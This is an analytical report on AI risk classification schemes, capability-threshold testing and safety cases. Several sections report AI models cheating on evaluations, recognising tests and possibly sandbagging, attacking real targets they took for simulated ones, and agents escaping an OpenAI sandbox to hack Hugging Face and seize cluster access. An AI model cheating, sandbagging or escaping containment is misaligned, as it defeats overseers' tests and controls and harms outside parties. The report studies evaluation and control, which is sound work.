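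Ranking risk levels assumes that a system that reaches a higher level also meets the criteria for the lower ones. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, a model reached the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. A general model that reaches CBRN-4 probably also reaches CBRN-3, but a specialised protein-design model might help a state laboratory and be useless to a student, so it could reach CBRN-4 without reaching CBRN-3.

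In Anthropic's policy, the same threshold number did not indicate equal danger across different risks. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, while AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, required only ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic removed the levels in the third version of the policy.

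The EU's tiers rank systems more by their legal duties than by measured risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes them as levels that lawmakers defined from the top down. The tiers also overlap, since a chatbot that screens job applicants can be high-risk and have transparency duties. Incident rates for each tier would help check the ranking, but most of the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 or later. After that, a low rate among high-risk systems could mean either that lawmakers had chosen the wrong systems or that the duties were working.

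### Do different assessors reach the same answer?

Raw agreement flatters a scheme in which most systems fall into one class, because two careless assessors would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two assessors each call 20 percent of systems high-risk and agree on 80 percent of all systems. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "high-risk" for 4 percent of systems (0.2 × 0.2) and "not high-risk" for 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68 percent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

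If two assessors each classify 20 of the same 100 systems as high-risk, but only ten systems are on both lists, they agree on 80 systems. The classification of the other 20 depends on who did the assessment. Kappa is about 0.38 in this case. If both assessors had classified half of the systems as high-risk, the same 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6, so kappa is hard to interpret without the share of systems in each class.

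*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports a test in which four raters independently sorted 87 of the EU Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three types. Their overall agreement on Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.69, which is conventionally considered substantial. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters agreed most about documentation duties and least where they had to judge whether a requirement pointed to a risk specific to AI. Classifying real systems is probably harder, because an assessor also has to find out what each system does.

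Studies of real systems mostly measure how often a system's classification is uncertain, rather than how often classifiers agree. The earliest, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), worked from drafts of the law, so it is now of historical interest. It classified 106 systems used in companies and found 18 percent high-risk, 42 percent low-risk and 40 percent unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where a mistake would matter most.

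*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) tested a series of questions, based on a draft of the Act, with people who had no legal training. The questions helped them classify AI systems by risk faster and more accurately. Participants also said the questions let them justify decisions they had made intuitively. That is useful when the intuition is right, but it can also make a wrong answer look well founded.

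For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built a similar tool based on the final text of the Act. They had 78 practitioners at one large company use it to classify their own systems, 11 under observation and 67 alone. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question of whether other EU product law required an outside assessment, which can require knowing the details of 20 pieces of legislation. The term "safety component" also caused difficulty, because the Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery rules. On the question about prohibited purposes, several of the observed participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and this often led to a wrong classification. Since each person classified a different system, the study cannot show whether two people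 would classify the same system the same way.

The appliedAI Institute came close to measuring that in its much larger study of startups. It collected public descriptions of 628 companies' products and had five language models classify each use by vote. Two experienced reviewers then checked the results but could not classify 69 companies. Of the other 559, they put 25.4 percent in the high-risk class, 26.3 percent under transparency duties and 48.3 percent in the low-risk class.

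The reviewers kept the machine's label for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6 percent. Calculated from the institute's table of results, kappa between the machine's labels and the final labels is 0.84. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers saw the machine's label before giving their own and may have deferred to it. Such deference could also explain why the table shows no high-risk startup that the machine missed. The two reviewers first checked the labels independently, so the institute could have calculated how often they agreed with each other, but the study doesn't report this.

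The institute also concludes that the high-risk share far exceeds the European Commission's 2021 estimate of 5 to 15 percent, but the comparison doesn't show this, because the Commission estimated a share of applications while the institute counted companies by their riskiest product. The companies had about four uses each. A company with one high-risk product and three that aren't counts as high-risk in the study, but only one of its four applications would count as high-risk in the Commission's figure. The reviewers also ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would lower the institute's share. The Commission's estimate may still be too low.

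Automated classification is less accurate for the lowest risk categories. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a system that labels written scenarios, and reports F1 scores of 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were right with the share of real cases that the system found, and 1 is perfect. Limited and minimal risk were much harder to tell apart, partly because the AI Act doesn't clearly define them. Confusing those two categories is less serious than misjudging whether a system is high-risk.

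The Commission has tried to reduce the uncertainty with draft guidance, open for comment until 23 June 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the draft contains general principles and examples from many sectors. Examples are a sensible choice, since Schnitzer and colleagues found that participants opened definitions and examples more than any other help. The Commission could test whether the guidance makes assessors agree more by having two groups classify the same systems, one with the guidance and one without, and comparing kappa within each group.

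None of these studies covers developers' capability levels. Kasirzadeh says Anthropic's levels need to be consistent across evaluators, but she doesn't measure whether they are. Several teams could test this by independently assessing the same models with the same evidence and comparing the levels they chose. The teams would probably agree on whether compute had grown enough to require a full assessment under the 2025 policy, but they could more easily disagree on whether a model was "sufficiently below" a threshold. Without such a test, an outsider can't tell how much a model's level depends on the team that assessed it. Even if the teams agreed, the levels could be wrong, because assessors with the same training can make the same mistake.

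### What happens to risks outside the list?

Under the EU Act, the minimal-risk class includes every system that the other classes leave out. A system that lawmakers examined and found harmless therefore gets the same label as one they never considered. The Commission can add uses to the Act's list of sensitive areas, but until it does, an overlooked system does not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

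Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar gap. It promised tests and expert consultation on cyberattacks but set no threshold for a model's hacking ability, so that ability alone would not trigger any level in the scheme.

Developers deliberately keep their lists of risks short. The Frontier Model Forum says that frameworks are most useful for dangers that a model makes worse than existing tools do, that could be severe, that have a credible path to harm, and that could strike suddenly or irreversibly. By 2025, its members largely agreed on listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour. This is a reasonable way to focus on emergencies, and many developers have other policies for lesser risks. But the last condition tends to exclude harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of trust in institutions that Kasirzadeh describes.

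A catalogue like MIT's is useful here because it does not have to trigger anything and so can be long. A reviewer could check whether a framework gives each entry a class, excludes it for a stated reason, or does not mention it. The unmentioned entries would be the framework's gaps. This check would still miss any risk that nobody has written about, because the catalogue is drawn from published work.

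Combinations of models, a problem Kasirzadeh raised, are harder to list. She suggests simulating how models interact, but doubts that the results would carry over well enough to be the only safeguard. Schemes that classify systems by use have a related problem with systems that do many things. Participants in Schnitzer and colleagues' study often struggled to classify these systems with confidence, as they did with products still in development.

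Other systems could belong to either of two classes. The appliedAI Institute's examples include software that predicts when machines will need repair, which may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind turbine. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses information about the employees.

A scheme needs a rule for doubtful cases, and that rule determines whether its errors place systems too high or too low. Anthropic's 2025 policy placed doubtful models in the higher class, as the company did with Claude Opus 4. The institute's voting tool gave tied cases the lower class, which the institute described as the conservative choice, though it is the less cautious one for a regulator worried about missed dangers.

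### When coarse classes are worth their errors

The main defence of rough categories is that they are quick to use. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts many of Cox's criticisms but argues that risk matrices produce timely results from a workshop and focus decision-makers on the highest priorities. He adds that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. A threshold lets a developer act at once instead of waiting for a precise estimate of biological risk, which might not arrive before the model is ready for release.

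The strength of this defence depends on what happens after a system is classified. A false alarm costs little if it leads to another round of tests, but a wrong high-risk label under the EU Act costs much more. A study for the Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute, estimated first-year compliance for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company of 50 people. The language models in the institute's study wrongly classified 49 low-risk startups as high-risk. If these errors had gone uncorrected and each startup had paid that much, the total would have been roughly €11 million to €16 million. Whether that is too much depends on how many dangerous systems would be caught by classifying this cautiously.

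The defence fails when people use the classes to divide up money or staff. Cox found that categories cannot support an effective allocation because they do not show how much risk each measure would remove. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking the most important controls. A developer can address both points by using a coarse level to decide when to act, and then its risk model to decide which safeguards to strengthen first.

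## Whether tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold

Developers usually conclude that a model is below a threshold by making two inferences. They infer that the model cannot do a task because it failed the task in testing. They then infer that the model cannot give enough help to someone who wants to cause the harm, because that person would need it to do the task. The first inference can be wrong if the model would have succeeded with other prompts or tools, if the grader marked it wrongly, or if the model recognised the test and behaved differently. The second can be wrong if the task has little to do with the harm.

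The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common methods. A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without. The Forum suggests that developers use the more demanding methods when a relative assessment is inconclusive. This saves effort, but a relative assessment repeats any mistake in the earlier safety judgment, and it cannot show that a model is safe if it is more capable than all its predecessors.

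Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it doesn't, because one genuine success establishes the ability, while a failure only makes it less likely that the model has it.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model attempts a task *n* times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

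*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 20 failures in 20 trials, the success rate could still be as high as 14 percent. After 300 failures in 300 trials, it could still be as high as 1 percent, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials that all fail.

Whether a 1 percent success rate is safe depends on what an attacker loses with each failed attempt. An attacker who loses nothing by failing and can try 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

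The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. A developer might reach 300 trials by running 15 tasks 20 times each. If the model fails a task once, it will probably fail it again for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the standard correction for clustered samples makes the 300 trials equivalent to about 29 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 10 percent.

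Even a correct calculation covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which attempts fail. The bound applies to this model's success rate on these tasks, with these prompts and tools, as marked by this grader. If the grader missed half of the successes, the 1 percent bound becomes 2 percent. If a determined attacker could get ten times the testers' success rate, the 1 percent bound becomes 10 percent. More trials don't help with either problem, because 3,000 attempts with bad prompts only give a precise estimate of the model's success rate with bad prompts.

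### Whether the task stands for the harm

Construct validity is a serious problem in biology, where two recent studies of novices point in different directions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Novices with AI clearly beat those with only the internet on most benchmarks, but the two groups did about equally well on virology questions that required long written answers.

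Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to learn tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

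Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80 percent chance, they would have needed about 400 people in each group, according to the usual formula for comparing two proportions. That is more than five times as many as they had.

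The researchers therefore also ran an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered result, but other parts of the data also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. It also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 versus 55.3 percent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

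The trial gives reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not make the average novice several times more likely to succeed at this kind of work. It does not provide that evidence for models released a year later. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk, because newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. Their participants were also not very demanding users. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone might not have changed the results much.

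The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had launched under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The results came out nine months after that launch and still don't show whether the model needed those safeguards, partly because of the low numbers and partly because nobody had defined how much help counts as "significant". Until someone puts a number on the threshold, a developer could read 1.42 as below it and 2.62 as above it, or call both insignificant, even with better data.

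Two of the trial's findings should stay useful for longer. It gives a rough success rate for novices without AI, which anyone planning a larger trial needs. It also shows that a model can score well on biology benchmarks and still give novices little practical help, so a high score alone does not show that the model has crossed the threshold. The gap between scores and practical help may be narrower for newer models, but only another trial could measure it.

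### Weak elicitation and wrong grades

A test can represent the harm well and still underrate the model if the testers don't draw out its best work. Anthropic made this mistake in 2024 when it left out step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts. Refusals cause a similar error, because a careless grader can mistake a model trained to decline dangerous requests for an incapable one. Hong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

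A developer can partly check whether its elicitation was good enough by doing more of it and seeing whether scores improve. If scores are still rising when the testers run out of time, they haven't found the model's limit. The estimate is more believable when scores have levelled off over several rounds of better prompts and tools, though someone may still find a better technique later.

Grading has become harder because models cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A grader that checks only the final answer would count some of these attempts as real successes.

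METR (2026) ran into the same problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how it treated the cheating.

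| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

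METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but the measurement METR had set out to make contributed little to it. The trend is also weak evidence here, because a threshold is meant to detect a model that departs from the trend, and the trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has done so.

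### Models that recognise a test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study from November, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test. Researchers have worried for years about the opposite problem, that a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

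Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. How they interpreted the test's purpose mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions and so treated the warning as something to ignore.

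The link between models' guesses and their results could have another cause, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. The test therefore partly measured how well a model could guess what the testers wanted. The experiment makes this explanation fairly convincing for this test, but six models and an approximate match between test and real cases are too little to support general conclusions with much confidence.

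Newer models from another developer may react more strongly to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hints at the purpose of the test.

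To correct a test score, a developer needs to know how much a model's recognition that it is being tested changes the result, but developers mostly report how often that recognition happens. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that recognition had shaped a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't tell from the 43 percent figure which way to adjust the results.

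Even how often models notice tests is becoming harder to measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. Either the newer model notices tests less often or it mentions them less often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an example of the second possibility: Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it had recognised tests but showed no sign of this in its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in its pre-release tests.

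A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes an AISI experiment in which researchers repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The model attacked just as often and justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying the model thought nothing was at stake, because it might think the same after release.

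Most of these findings are about how models behave rather than what they can do, which is what a capability threshold concerns. The equivalent worry for capability tests is that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it could. If a model sandbagged as often as the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study mentioned being tested, only 49 to 129 of 300 failed trials would be informative, and the upper bound on its success rate would rise from 1 percent to between 2 and 6 percent. Nobody has shown that models sandbag this often, but models may also recognize tests without saying so, which could make the true figure higher.

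The evidence for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests is still circumstantial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report of the model's test results, says the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The model also scored slightly lower on some biology tests, although the outside testers Sequitur Research and SecureBio found large improvements and mixed results, respectively. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. That would explain the pattern, but so would ordinary differences between the testers' methods.

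*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies: making tests resemble real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and directly suppressing their ability to recognize tests. OpenAI has tried the first. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers remove identifying details from real conversations and see how a new model continues them. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, that a model may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Test designers will have to keep revising their tests. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has agreed to review some of OpenAI's internal tests.

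### Claude Opus 4.6: ruling out by judgement

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating entry-level research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required a written case covering the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic did much of this anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report, which assesses how a model might undermine the company's work, for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 along with its determination that the model had not crossed the threshold.

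Anthropic handled an uncertain judgement sensibly, because the most important precaution no longer depended on it. Admitting that the judgement was subjective also made it more credible than a confident claim would have been. But Anthropic did not say in its announcement what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion, so outsiders have no way to show that the judgement was wrong.

A sabotage report also faces the measurement problem. It has to consider what the model would do, and tests of behaviour can be distorted if the model recognises that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* says Apollo Research could not assess Opus 4.6 properly, and that one reason Apollo gave was how strongly the model recognised tests.

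### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI reached a firm conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in under four weeks. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal.

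On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls, because the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

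OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

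A working attack on an unknown flaw is strong evidence because it can't be a memorised answer and doesn't depend on how a grader interprets a score. But it falls somewhat short of the threshold as written. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, while the first condition requires "many" critical systems. It also didn't say how much the experts contributed, although both conditions limit human help. The company must have extrapolated from a few impressive cases to the general ability.

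Later results make the extrapolation look reasonable. In November, CNA reported OpenAI's claim that its researchers had used a related model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to help develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. But GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised model and people were working with it, so these numbers are better evidence of how many flaws a model can help find and exploit than of how well it can work on its own.

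If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have spent most of August developing a Critical model under weaker protection. Astra is the strongest example so far of why developers should act when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. It also shows that better tests can sometimes resolve that uncertainty quickly. This was easier in cybersecurity than it would be in biology, because testers can safely let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, but they cannot let a novice finish making a biological weapon.

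### When "cannot rule out" counts as crossed

Treating a threshold as crossed whenever a developer can't rule it out is cautious. It also makes statistical sense, because tests are more likely to underrate a model than overrate it, and missing a dangerous model usually does more harm than restricting a harmless one. But people then learn much less about a model from hearing that it has crossed a threshold.

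Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that the tests fail to clear 95 percent of the dangerous models and 40 percent of the harmless ones. Under the cautious rule, which labels every model that isn't cleared as crossing the threshold, only about 21 percent of the labelled models are dangerous. Clearance is stronger evidence, since fewer than 1 percent of the cleared models are dangerous.

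Now suppose that the tests get worse at ruling things out, as Anthropic reported for AI research, and clear only 10 percent of the harmless models. The share of labelled models that are dangerous falls to about 10 percent, almost the same as among all models. The label then gives almost no information about whether a model is dangerous, and the developer applies strict safeguards to nearly everything it builds.

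Such a rule can also lead staff to stop taking a threshold seriously, if they see model after model cross it without any sign of the ability it describes. That pattern would give managers a good argument for loosening the threshold. A later crossing backed by solid evidence, like Astra's, would then get less attention than it deserves.

Developers could remain as cautious while reporting more information by using three verdicts: shown to be above the threshold, shown to be below it, and undetermined. An undetermined model would get the same safeguards as one above the threshold, but readers would know that tests had not settled which side it was on. OpenAI effectively did this in August when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability and confirmed the rating only later. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.

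When a developer can't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, it should state which test it will run next and what results would place the model above or below the threshold. Otherwise, it can leave the question open for as long as it likes. Some cases would remain undetermined even with such a plan. A biology trial would need about 800 people to detect a doubling of novices' odds of success, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the results were available.

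## Whether the required safeguards are shown to be enough

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to decide whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI says that under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the phrase still has no numerical definition.

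In addition to testing the model's abilities, the developer needs evidence that the safeguards work against whoever is trying to get past them, and that they are switched on wherever the model runs. Ability tests alone can't show that the safeguards are enough.

### How much protection tests can show

In the worked example on biological attacks, safeguards had to remove 90 percent of the added deaths. Safety engineers state such requirements as safety integrity levels (SILs), which set how often a protective system may fail when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the scale. The last column of the table below uses the earlier formula for a run of failures to show how many test attacks in a row a safeguard must stop before a developer can be 95 percent confident that it reaches each level.

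| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Attacks stopped in a row |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001 to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Removing 90 percent of the risk only just reaches the lowest level. 29 attempts would be enough to show it if the test attacks were a fair sample of real ones, but they usually aren't. People who find a weakness in a filter can use it again and tell others, whereas a pressure valve doesn't fail more often because someone has found out how to make it fail. A filter that stopped 999 of 1,000 test attacks might stop very few real ones once the attack that got through became widely known. The developer therefore needs an argument that connects the test results to real use.

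### A safety case in parts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the debate about applying them to frontier AI has only begun. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

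A safety case starts from a top claim and divides it into sub-claims, each with its own evidence. It should also list defeaters, which are doubts that would make a claim fail if they were correct. Critics sometimes complain that people who write safety cases look only for support. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that safety engineers introduced defeaters to address this.

For example, a developer testing a model's hacking skills might make the top claim that if the model tries to attack outside systems, staff will stop it before it does serious damage.

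| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors run on every test of the model | A list of all runs, matched against a list of monitored runs | One kind of run is exempt |
| The monitors recognise an attack | The share of planted attacks that they catch | Real attacks look different from the planted ones |
| The alert reaches someone who can act | Unannounced drills, including at night | False alarms have taught staff to ignore alerts |
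| Stopping the run stops the attack | Timed shutdowns of real workloads | The attack continues on another computer |
| Staff have time to act before the damage is done | Measurements of how fast the model works | The next model is much faster |

All five sub-claims have to be true for the top claim to hold, because even perfect detection is useless if nobody receives the alert. Suppose the developer is 90 percent confident in each sub-claim, and that they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change its confidence in the others. Its confidence in the top claim is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59 percent. To be 90 percent confident in the top claim, it would need to be about 98 percent confident in each sub-claim.

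The remaining 41 percent is the chance that the argument contains at least one flaw. The chance of a disaster is lower, since the model may never attempt an attack.

Dependence between the sub-claims can raise or lower confidence in the top claim. If the five sub-claims, each held with 90 percent confidence, were all true or all false together, perhaps because they relied on the same competent team, confidence in the top claim would be 90 percent. If no two could be false at once, their 10 percent chances of being false would add up, leaving 50 percent. Confidence in the top claim could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, and the developer has to justify any more exact figure by explaining how the sub-claims are related.

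Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect on backup safeguards, because adding a safeguard helps much less if the same mistake can disable all of them. Suppose a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) and a monitor each fail 10 percent of the time, and either is enough to prevent harm. If their failures are independent, both fail at once 1 percent of the time. If half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, both fail at once about 5 percent of the time.

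### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company ran the tests in a sandbox and disabled certain safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true abilities. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the usual guardrails were off because OpenAI expected the models to stay inside the sandbox. The sandbox was therefore almost the only protection for the outside world.

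It didn't hold. Agents running on the two models reached the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded source code. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports. (METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published a separate analysis, which Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes.)

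The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

One escape is enough to refute the claim that a sandbox can contain a particular model, though it doesn't establish a failure rate or prove that other sandboxes would fail. This escape also shows how OpenAI's layers of protection depended on each other. The monitors that look for misbehaving models weren't running on these tests, as Diario TI notes. OpenAI had concentrated them on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Trust in the sandbox was one reason OpenAI ran the tests with less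 protection elsewhere, so the sandbox's failure and the lack of monitoring were connected. OpenAI's report lists the need for independent security controls among its lessons.

OpenAI also had evidence against its assumption well before the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that the evaluation continued after another alert on 27 June. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. If a safety case had named "a model reaches the internet" as a defeater, someone would have had to stop the tests in May or explain in writing why they could continue.

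Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, made a related criticism in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), before OpenAI published its report. He says that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. A safety case has the same weakness if nobody reassesses it when the model, its tools or its task change.

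### What OpenAI changed

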